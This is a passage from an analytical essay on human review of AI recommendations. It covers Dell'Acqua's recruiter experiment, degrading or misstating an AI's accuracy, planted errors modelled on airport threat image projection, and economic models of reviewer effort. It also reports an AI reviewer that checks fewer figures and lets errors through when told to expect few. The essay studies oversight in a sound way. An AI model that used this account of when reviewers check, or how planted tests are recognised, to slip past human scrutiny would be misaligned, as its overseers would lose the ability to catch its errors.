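Suppose a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the AI is. Among good candidates the score has density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹, and among bad ones *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. When *a* = 1, good and bad candidates are equally likely to get any given score, so the score is worthless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores crowd toward 1 and bad candidates' scores toward 0. By Bayes' rule,

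odds that the candidate is good = odds before the score × (*s*/(1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹.

The recruiter can go by the score, or she can investigate the candidate and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and investigating reduces her payoff by a fixed amount *C*, which is less than one half. If the score leaves her thinking that the candidate is good with probability *P*, her best guess is right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Investigating gives her 1 − *C* for certain, so she does it only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* = 0.10, she investigates everyone whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and trusts the score for the rest. In the checking rule, by contrast, the AI was equally reliable on every case, so the reviewer checked everything or nothing.

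A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that middle range. Dell'Acqua shows that team accuracy therefore falls and then rises as precision increases. A recruiter who starts out unsure investigates everyone if the AI is worthless and no one if it is perfect, and she is always right in both cases. Between these extremes, she trusts some misleading scores.

Where the low point falls depends on *C*. The table applies the model to a pool in which half the candidates are good. An AI that recommends everyone scoring above 0.5 is then right with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵃ, so 75% accuracy corresponds to *a* = 2 and 85% to *a* ≈ 2.74.

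| AI alone | Investigated (*C* = 0.10) | Team accuracy (*C* = 0.10) | Investigated (*C* = 0.30) | Team accuracy (*C* = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 40% | 91.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 20% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 6% | 97.2% |

In the model, recruiters decide slightly better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI when the penalty for effort is below about 0.20, and worse when it is higher. An employer would therefore have to know how large this penalty is to tell whether the weaker AI is the better choice.

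The model also assumes, to keep the mathematics simple, that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort only improved the recruiter's judgment, the curve would look more like a J, because decisions made with a worthless AI would no longer be perfect.

### 181 recruiters and 44 applications

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters on an online freelancing platform. He paid them their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter had an hour to go through 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, judging mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's maths, so he could mark every decision right or wrong. Recruiters clicked buttons to open parts of each application, and the website recorded their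 clicks and time.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI, and each of the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The perfect "AI" reported the correct answer. The other two came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers had written algorithms for the same data. The 85% AI was the best of these algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two of middling quality. No one had made the 75% AI by deliberately degrading a better one.

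Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They all judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, if they had one. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether it was correct. They got no feedback on the remaining 32. The main analysis covers only those 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 5,184 decisions by 162 people.

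The table's figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The estimates adjust for characteristics such as education and hourly rate.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, correct | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters, correct | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
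| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

### A higher score without clearly better decisions

Recruiters with the 75% AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from about two points worse to four points better.

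The claim that the weaker AI led to better performance rests on the confidence-weighted score. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. A decision made with extreme confidence scored 10 if it was correct and 1 if it was wrong. The 75% group scored 0.21 points higher on this measure (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and initial accuracy).

Most of that lead probably comes from confidence. The perfect AI raised the share of correct decisions by 12.5 percentage points and the score by 0.76, so each extra percentage point adds about 0.06 to the score. The other 0.15 of the lead would then come from recruiters with the 75% AI being surer when they were right or less sure when they were wrong. An employer could use that confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a colleague, but it doesn't affect the candidate unless someone acts on it.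 Dell'Acqua registered both measures before the experiment, so he did not pick the favourable one afterwards. But a borderline result on one of two main measures is weak support for such a surprising claim.

The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent one and a half times as long on each application as recruiters without AI. They did not open significantly more of the application, so they may have spent the extra time rereading it or comparing their own view with the AI's. If the one-point gain in correct decisions is real, each extra correct decision took about 19 minutes of recruiters' time.

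This pattern only partly fits the idea that people put in less effort when the AI is good. In the model, effort should be greatest without AI and disappear with a perfect one. In the experiment, recruiters with no AI, with the 85% AI and with the perfect AI all spent about 19 or 20 seconds and made about eight clicks, so the 85% AI crowded out little or no effort. The 75% AI made recruiters work longer than they did without AI, which still needs explaining.

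The extra time also shrank, from about 12 seconds per application in the first 16 applications to about 8 in the last 16. Accuracy stayed roughly three points above the no-AI group's in both halves. Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over the other groups did not grow.

He attributes the result mainly to experienced recruiters. The gap between the 75% and 85% AIs on the ten-point score was 0.23 among recruiters who reported considerable experience and 0.05 among the rest. But the rest were only 49 people across four groups, and he reports no test of whether the two gaps differ. The recruiters also reported their experience after finishing the task, which may have affected their answers. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI (11 percentage points, against 17 for the rest), which supports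 his view that they were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, whether or not that helped.

### The same AIs without the recruiters

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compared each group with its AI working alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI were about as accurate as the AI, so their changes to its recommendations corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Recruiters with the 85% AI were about 11 points less accurate than the AI alone. An employer with the 85% AI would get 85% of these decisions right by letting it decide, and about 75% by giving recruiters the 75% AI instead. Collins concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this, and that if anything the recruiters were too alert.

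The error rates support him. The 85% AI was wrong on about 15 applications in 100, while the recruiters who used it were wrong on about 26. At least 11 of those 26 errors must have been rejections of right advice. Judging by the share of advice they followed, the recruiters probably rejected about 18 right recommendations and followed about 7 wrong ones. Overreliance, the problem a weaker AI is supposed to reduce, therefore accounts for less than a third of their errors. Recruiters with the perfect AI rejected about 15 recommendations in 100, though they were told that more than 99% were correct. Almog's participants also ended up less accurate than an AI whose accuracy they knew.

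By the same calculation, recruiters given the 75% AI would have followed only about one wrong recommendation per 100 applications and rejected about 23 right ones. People who are right 72% of the time working alone are unlikely to catch nearly all of an AI's mistakes, so the published rate at which recruiters followed the AI may be somewhat off. The result still suggests that these recruiters became more suspicious of the AI's advice in general, including the advice that was right.

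Recruiters may be useful in real hiring in ways that the comparison with the AI alone didn't test. Dell'Acqua points out that applicants can use websites to tailor their CVs to screening software, and a person might notice. Employers also care about more than maths. The experiment deliberately left these factors out, so it also can't show that a weaker AI would help recruiters deal with them.

Collins also noticed that the two groups read different descriptions of their AIs. Recruiters with the 85% AI were told that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected. Those with the 75% AI were told that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and that the company was "pleased". Any of these phrases might have affected how hard recruiters worked. He doubts that the percentages did, since people seldom react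 differently to figures so close together.

The recruiters could hardly have noticed the difference in accuracy themselves, because in the eight practice applications with feedback, the 85% AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the 75% AI would make 2. The longer working times are therefore better evidence for the effect of telling people their AI is weaker than for the effect of giving them a weaker AI. Collins expects the effects on time and effort to hold up better in a repeat of the experiment than the effect on accuracy.

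Nobody appears to have run that repeat, and by October 2026 the paper did not seem to have come out in a journal. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an undated article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, still cites it as a 2022 working paper. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), did appear in *Organization Science*.

Retellings have made the result sound stronger than it is. The HBS AI Institute calls it "clear and striking" that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI, but doesn't mention that the two groups made about the same number of correct decisions. Ethan Mollick claims in his book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than recruiters with none, but in the data those with high-quality AI did slightly better. The HBS AI Institute warns against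 simply deploying worse models, and suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain or prompting people to think before they see a recommendation.

### Cutting an AI from 92% to 85%

Under the checking rule, deliberately making the AI less accurate could raise the team's accuracy. With the earlier numbers (a catch rate of *d* = 0.7, a cost of *c* = 0.10 and a reward of *B* = 1), a reviewer accepts everything from the 92% accurate AI. If the designers cut its accuracy to 85%, the average benefit of a check rises to 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, just above the cost. The reviewer then starts to check, and team accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.85 + 0.105 = 0.955.

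No cut can do much better than that. Reviewers check only if the AI's accuracy is below

1 − *c*/(*dB*) ≈ 0.857,

and team accuracy just below that point is

1 − (1 − *d*)*c*/(*dB*) ≈ 0.957.

Making an AI less accurate can help only if its original accuracy is between 85.7% and 95.7%. Below that range, reviewers already check the AI, so reducing its accuracy only does harm. Above it, the original AI performs better without checking than any degraded version does with checking.

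The width of that range is *c*/*B*, the cost of a check divided by the reward for a correct decision, which is ten percentage points here. If a check cost only 0.02, degradation would be worthwhile for AIs between about 97.1% and 99.1% accurate. Degrading a very accurate AI can therefore be worthwhile only when the cost of checking is low, and the possible gain is then small, at most two percentage points in this example.

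Even inside the range, cutting the AI's accuracy is risky. At 85% accuracy, the benefit of a check exceeds its cost by only 0.005. A reviewer whose cost is 0.11 would keep accepting all the AI's advice, and her accuracy would fall to 85%. If reviewers differ, about two thirds of them have to start checking before average accuracy returns to 92%. Designers could widen the margin by reducing the AI's accuracy further, but if it falls to 80%, the best possible result is 94%.

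The benefit of checking also depends on how often reviewers reject right answers. If they reject 5% of the right answers they check, the final accuracy with the 85% accurate AI is about 91%, which is lower than the original AI's accuracy without checking. The recruiters rejected at least 11 of every 85 right recommendations, or about 13%.

Cutting the AI's accuracy also makes the reviewer put 0.10 of effort into every case to gain 0.035 in decision accuracy. This is worthwhile only if the organisation values a correct decision at nearly three times what the reviewer earns for it. Such an organisation would do better to leave the advice unchanged and pay reviewers more for correct decisions.

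Higher pay becomes less practical as AI improves. The reward has to exceed about 1.8 when the AI is right 92% of the time, but about 14 when it is right 99% of the time. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon also conclude that motivating people to oversee a more reliable AI can cost more. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes a way to pay for effort through audits and proves that it keeps effort above zero at a finite cost, however accurate the AI is.

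Apart from any effect on effort, a less accurate AI can help people more if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) had 110 people watch short animations of coloured dots and say which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. People were right 55% of the time before the advice. Their accuracy rose to 67% with an AI that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence was uninformative. It rose to 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but was nearly always more confident when right than when wrong.

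The confidence scores explain this gain, and lowering the AI's accuracy added nothing. Another group, whose AI was 66% accurate and had equally informative confidence scores, also reached 78%. A designer choosing between two AIs might sensibly take the less accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to its mistakes, but that is no reason to lower an AI's accuracy deliberately.

### Noise that reviewers do not notice

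Designers could create a less accurate AI by adding noise to a good one. To lower a yes-or-no AI's accuracy from 92% to 85%, they would reverse a random 8.3% of its recommendations. If they did so without telling anyone, reviewers would have no reason to start checking until they noticed the extra errors, and team accuracy would be 85% until then.

Reviewers could take a long time to notice the noise. Even a reviewer who learned the right answer after every case would need about 60 cases before the expected extra errors exceeded ordinary variation by two standard deviations. Many reviewers get little feedback, and one who never checks may get none. Reviewers might notice sooner if the noise reversed advice on easy cases, where the mistake is obvious, but they would then catch only the easiest errors.

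Secret noise also leads reviewers to overrate the AI, which is more dangerous than underrating it in the model presented in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026). Workers in the model divide limited time between doing each project well and taking on more projects. If they know how capable the AI is, a more capable one improves total output. If they underrate it, output still rises with the AI's capability, but more slowly. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI reduces output. This result is theoretical and doesn't include estimates of how large either effect would be for an employer.

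Telling reviewers that the AI is now 85% accurate avoids the secrecy and is closer to what the recruiters experienced. But the recruiters did not know that a better algorithm existed, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would react if they learned that their employer had degraded the advice on purpose. They might check it carefully, or they might resent the extra work and ignore it.

### Saying that the AI is worse than it is

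If reviewers work harder because they *believe* the AI is weak, the employer could understate its accuracy without degrading its advice. Suppose the AI is right 92% of the time and the employer says 85%. The reviewer thinks a check is worth 0.105, so she checks. Team accuracy is then 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7 = 97.6%, compared with 95.5% when the employer actually lowers the AI's accuracy to 85%. Collins suggested a similar but milder test, in which the 85% AI would come with the 75% AI's description but keep its true accuracy figure.

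Dell'Acqua's model supports the idea in theory. He proves that recruiters who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions, because they investigate candidates they would otherwise have judged by the AI's score. But he explains that this follows from assuming that effort always reveals the truth. The proof doesn't cover people who underrate the AI and replace its right answers with their own wrong ones.

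That loss can be large with real reviewers. Someone who is right 88% of the time on her own has good reason to prefer her own answers to those of an AI she believes is 85% accurate. If the AI is really 92% accurate, she will be four percentage points less accurate than if she had followed it. Checking the 92% accurate AI raises accuracy only if reviewers reject fewer than about 6% of its right answers, and the recruiters rejected far more than that.

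Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a slightly different kind of understatement. They asked 126 people to recognise cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The confidence shown with each of its suggestions averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People shown understated confidence adopted the advice less often than those shown accurate confidence (40% against 57%) and rejected more good advice. The AI raised their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, against 11.9 for the accurate-confidence group. Only 29% of the people shown understated confidence realised that it was too low.

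This is good evidence that understating the AI's confidence causes underreliance, but it does not test the proposed benefit of making people work harder. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, so its stated confidence could not increase their effort on that first answer. It could only affect how they used the advice, and understating it did harm there.

Understating an AI's confidence may be more useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people practised a classification task while seeing an AI's overly cautious probabilities, corrected probabilities or plain categories. The overly cautious probabilities improved how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. This might later help people decide when to ask for advice, but it doesn't mean they make more correct decisions.

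Some firms may also have a financial reason not to correct workers who underrate the AI. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays for the AI on every project, so workers tend to take on more projects than is best for the firm. Workers who underrate the AI spend longer on each project and take on fewer, so correcting their belief can reduce profit.

### Honesty and blame

Adding noise harms some people whom the organisation could identify. In 1,000 cases, the 92% accurate AI makes 80 errors, and a reviewer who accepts everything lets them all through. If the designers add noise and the reviewer checks every case, 45 errors get through. In about 23 of those, the AI had the right answer, but the designers reversed it and the reviewer missed the change. The system's records might show which ones. A hospital could truthfully say that noise had reduced the total number of mistakes, but that would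 be a poor justification to give a patient whose correct diagnosis it had replaced with a wrong one.

An employer who merely buys a weaker algorithm is in a less awkward position, because nobody discarded a better answer for that patient. The difference may matter to the patient and in court, though how much it matters in court would depend on the law.

Understating the AI's accuracy spares the patient from degraded advice but deceives the reviewer. If she overrides a correct recommendation because her employer understated the AI's reliability, the employer shares responsibility for the mistake and may still blame her. The false figure would also mislead anyone else who relied on it, such as a manager deciding whether the AI was safe enough to use.

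The deception may not last, either. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people during practice whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on its answers. Three quarters of those whose AI understated its confidence then recognised this. But they trusted the AI's predictions less than people who had not been told, and kept rejecting good advice. If an employer admits to understating an AI's accuracy, reviewers may not believe the true figure.

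Noise can at least be reversible if the system keeps the original recommendation. The system can then restore the original after the reviewer has accepted the false one and before anyone acts on the decision. The false recommendation works as a planted error that doesn't have to harm the patient.

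## Planted errors in airport X-ray screening

Many airports test their screeners, the security officers who check X-ray images of passengers' bags, with planted items. Threat image projection (TIP) software occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray. When a screener reports the weapon, she immediately gets a message that it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that TIP gives screeners more threats to find and regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. It also records their hit rate, the share of fictional weapons they catch. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

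An employer who degrades an AI's advice risks wrong decisions about real people. TIP software keeps track of the weapons it adds, so reporting one need not delay a passenger and missing one lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. But the bag is real, and someone still has to inspect it without the fictional weapon. Some systems avoid this by showing a pre-recorded image of a complete bag, which works only where screeners can't see the actual luggage.

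TIP involves no AI recommendation, so the airport evidence shows how people search for rare things and bears only indirectly on how they review advice.

### Why people miss rare threats

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people's miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task was about four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the rates as 30% and 7%.

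Some of the extra misses are what a sensible person would accept. Researchers distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a weapon from a harmless object, from the criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before reporting one. To keep the total cost of her mistakes low, she should report a weapon if

*L* > (odds against a weapon) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

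where *L* is how many times more likely the image would be if the bag held a weapon. If both mistakes are equally costly, *L* must exceed 1 when half the bags hold weapons, and 99 when one in a hundred does.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people mainly change their criterion, wanting more evidence before they report one. They can still tell targets from other objects about as well as before. The change was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since that feedback kept showing them that almost nothing was a target. TIP's feedback on the fictional weapons has the opposite effect, because it reminds screeners that there are threats to find.

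Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a simpler explanation for many of the misses. People get so used to answering "no target" that they sometimes give that answer even when they have seen one, and they can correct the mistake if the experiment lets them. An undo button would be an easy remedy. But the misses have been harder to get rid of with X-ray images of cluttered bags.

### Bursts of frequent targets

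Wolfe's group tested seven remedies in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together raised detection. The only remedy that worked was an occasional burst of trials with many targets and feedback. It also raised false alarms, which in an airport means more searches of harmless bags.

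The group then tried a burst on 125 newly trained American screeners (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth, which came with feedback, and rare again in the fifth. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the screeners found more of the objects in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may account for some of that improvement, because the fifth set always came last. Caruso and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of such bursts to a lower criterion for reporting a threat, so some extra false alarms are likely.

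### Planted targets scattered through the work

A burst takes screeners away from real bags for a while. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets work as well when scattered through the task, as they are in TIP. In the first of four experiments, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either as a burst in which half had a T or as scattered trials that all had one. Both versions raised the hit rate on the real trials by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

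In the other experiments, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared among the planted targets. The table gives hit rates from the last two experiments, in which one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%.

| | No planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Third experiment (32 students), both letters | 68.0% | 75.6% |
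| Fourth experiment (81 students), both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Fourth experiment, letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Fourth experiment, letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The three-point gain for the seldom-planted letter could be due to chance. For some students in the second experiment, the planted targets included only one of the two letters, and their hit rate for the other did not improve at all.

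Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests a reason, which is that planted targets directed students' attention to a familiar kind of target without making them search more thoroughly. When there was no target, students looked at about 17 of the 24 items with or without planted targets. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often among the planted targets. In the other experiments, students took 5% to 8% longer to decide that nothing was there when targets were planted, so planted targets may also increase effort a little.

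The benefit also took a lot of extra work. In the fourth experiment, students completed 50 extra trials for every 150 real ones. The 150 real trials contained 30 targets, so a gain of 5.7 percentage points means students found fewer than two more targets, or about one for every 29 extra trials.

The low false-alarm rates may not carry over to harder tasks, because an L is easy to tell from a T when looked at properly. Becker and colleagues say this needs testing on more difficult images. *Individual differences* reports more false alarms after the bursts in the 2007 study, which used images of luggage.

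In the fourth experiment, only half the students got feedback on the planted targets, and the gain from planting did not differ significantly between the two halves. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who miss a planted target and are never told have no reason to think that targets are common.

There is less evidence from real work. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners said TIP made the job more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check the finding. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image.

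### A tenth of the queue

In the running example, the AI is right 92% of the time and the reviewer accepts everything. Suppose planted errors now make up a tenth of her queue. She sees wrong advice on

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 17.2%

of items. A check is then worth 0.172 × 0.7 = 0.120, which exceeds its cost of 0.10, so she checks. The advice on real cases is as good as ever, and team accuracy on them rises to 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.976. Cutting the AI's accuracy to 85% gave only 0.955. The price is about 11% more cases, because the reviewer handles 10 items for every 9 real ones.

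This works only if she can't tell which errors are planted without checking, and if catching one earns her the same reward as correcting a real mistake. A higher reward would achieve the same accuracy with no extra cases but, as Bastani and Cachon argue, the pay needed rises as the AI improves. Planted errors avoid this by giving the reviewer more to find. If they make up a share *f* of the queue, the reviewer checks when

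[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)]·*d*·*B* > *c*.

The table compares the two methods, with *c* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.7 throughout.

| AI accuracy | Reward needed without planting | Planted share needed if *B* = 1 | Accuracy gained by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1.79 | 6.8% | 5.6 points |
| 95% | 2.86 | 9.8% | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 14.3 | 13.4% | 0.7 points |
| 99.9% | 143 | 14.2% | 0.07 points |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the reward needed grows without limit, while the planted share never has to exceed one seventh. The last column shows that checking very accurate AI achieves little, even though planting looks like the better method there. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer would handle about 15% more items and check every one to gain 0.7 points. That gain would justify her effort only if the organisation valued a correct decision at more than 16 times what she earns for it.

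An employer can also combine planted errors with pay. It often can't reward correct decisions on real cases because it doesn't know which ones were correct. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that a human screener would be unnecessary if anyone knew the right answer. The employer does know the right answer for planted errors, so it can reward reviewers for catching them. In the running example, planting errors in 1% of the queue would be enough if catching one earned the reviewer about 6.4 instead of 1.

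*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* gives this idea some support. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Increasing the reward for finding a rare target may therefore achieve less than making the target appear more often.

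### Failures in training and reviewers of AI output

A cheaper option is to plant errors only during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its advice, but they were still at risk of following a wrong recommendation. The experiment is closer to AI review than TIP is, because participants were judging advice. But it was small, and a single experiment can't show how long the effect would last in a job where the aid is nearly always right.

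Published tests of planted errors with people who review AI output seem to be scarce. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested a related idea on an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. Lijo varied the error rate the reviewer was told to expect. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched abruptly between checking little and checking nearly everything, much as the checking rule predicts. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

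Lijo's model of a reviewer who can choose how long to check is more useful here. If *q* is the error rate she expects, *κ* the average time it takes to find an error that is present, and *q*† the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, she checks for

*κ* · ln(*q*/*q*†).

If the reviewer treats planted and real errors alike, raising the error rate she sees from 8% to 17.2% adds about 0.77*κ* to every check, or nearly four minutes if *κ* is five. The number of real errors she misses falls by a little over half. Planting can therefore help even a reviewer who already does some checking. In this model, the extra time is worthwhile when she cares less about a mistake than the people it affects do, but wasteful if her stake in the outcome already matches the organisation's.

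### Recognisable plants and unfamiliar errors

Reviewers who recognise planted errors can catch them without checking anything else. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate the realism of 600 images from the airport's own system that contained fictional weapons. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them. One gun, for example, was on top of a small purse. Weapons looked unrealistic far more often when they were projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into bags (8%).

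The screeners had just spent an hour learning what to look for, so they would probably notice fewer of these flaws in a normal shift. When asked whether the weapon simply looked artificial, they said yes for only 14% of the images. Still, recognising a third of the planted errors would matter a great deal in the running example. If the reviewer spots 34% of them at a glance, wrong advice makes up about 14.3% of the remaining items, and checking one is worth 0.100, which only just covers her effort. If she recognised any more of the planted errors, or if checking took slightly more effort, she would go back to accepting everything.

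Recognisable planted images also inflate the hit rate. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fictional weapons, but Riz à Porta and colleagues expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones in realistic hiding places. They consider the hit rate more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating real detection, since those who do well on TIP also do well on a certification test. Such comparisons need complete data, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2016 that airports had not sent complete TIP data to the national database, which limited its use in training.

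Making planted errors realistic doesn't solve the problem of errors that nobody thought to plant. In the second experiment by Becker and colleagues, people got no better at finding the target that was never planted, and a language model or diagnostic system can be wrong in more ways than that experiment had target letters. If planted errors help the reviewer catch only half the kinds of mistake the AI makes, accuracy on real cases rises to 94.8% instead of 97.6%. An organisation could plant the AI's own past mistakes, which would be realistic, but a new version of the AI may make different ones.

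Planted errors also change how much evidence is enough to override the AI. In the running example, the odds that the AI's advice is right are 11.5 to 1 on real cases but only 4.8 to 1 across the whole queue. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer who goes by the queue will override real advice on less than half the evidence she should require. Feedback that deliberately exaggerates the number of misses can have a similar effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which it made people too ready to report cancer.

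Overriding right answers undoes much of the benefit of checking and can also make planted errors less effective. If the reviewer knows that she abandons 5% of the right answers she checks, a check is worth only about 0.079 to her. Planting errors in a tenth of the queue is then no longer enough to make her check, and they would have to make up 13% of it.

The reviewer may also lose trust in the AI. With planted errors in a tenth of the cases, the advice is right only 82.8% of the time, so she may start to prefer her own answers, as she might if her employer understated the AI's accuracy. The immediate message in TIP is valuable because it tells the reviewer that the mistake came from the test. If an organisation never reveals which errors it planted, reviewers may blame the AI for them.

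Finally, planted errors add cases to review, so they might persuade reviewers that checking is worthwhile but leave them too little time to do it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that people can review properly only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the hours available. If an organisation adds 11% more items without adding staff, the time for each falls by 10%. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less valid on average.

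## Models of when a rational reviewer decides worse with advice

A reviewer with limited hours must choose how carefully to check each case. Economists often model this choice as rational inattention, an idea that began with Sims (2003). In these models, the reviewer gathers information, perhaps by reading a file, ordering a test or looking for longer, until the likely improvement in her decision no longer justifies gathering more. She then acts on what she knows. She makes no reasoning errors, so bias can't explain why advice leads her to worse decisions when it does.

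In these models, decision quality is the average payoff from the final decisions, which is what matters to patients and customers. The reviewer's welfare is that payoff minus the cost of the information she bought. In the worked example, replacing an 80% accurate AI with a 92% accurate one raised the reviewer's welfare by eight points per case but made her decisions two points less accurate.

A rationally inattentive reviewer can always ignore advice, so it can harm her decisions only by changing what she investigates or how much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that advice can also do harm when someone treats overlapping evidence as independent, as the radiologists reading chest X-rays did, but she doesn't make that mistake. She also doesn't feel worse about an error because she defied a recommendation, unlike the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

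### An employer who wants effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who must choose whether an AI or an employee decides. The AI's choices fit the employer's interests more closely, but the employer may also want the employee to put effort into learning how good the options are. In that case, the employer is more likely to let the employee decide, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

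A constructed example shows how investing less could make sense. Suppose the AI decides a share *r* of cases and is right on 95% of them, and an employee decides the rest. She has to study each case before she knows who will decide it. Studying costs her 0.10 and raises her accuracy from 60% to 90%, so with a reward of 1 for a correct decision, she studies only if

(1 − *r*) × 0.30 > 0.10.

If the AI decides 60% of cases, the reviewer studies, and 93% of all decisions are right. If it decides 70%, she stops studying, and only 84.5% are right. To get back above 93%, the employer would need an AI that could decide more than 94% of cases.

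The argument is theoretical and can't tell an employer how much effort real employees would withdraw.

### Two possible states

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, reach the more reassuring conclusion that, in their model, a machine always improves the overall accuracy of a person who keeps the final decision. The model has two possible states of the world and two possible answers. The machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which the person absorbs without effort. The person can then gather more information, which does take effort.

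The reason lies in how the model prices information. The price depends on how much uncertainty the information removes, measured by Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability *P*, entropy is

−*P* ln *P* − (1 − *P*) ln(1 − *P*).

This is 0.69 when *P* = 0.5, 0.33 when *P* = 0.9 and zero when she is certain. If both mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer who pays λ per unit of entropy removed has a target confidence of

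*e*^(*B*/λ) / (1 + *e*^(*B*/λ)),

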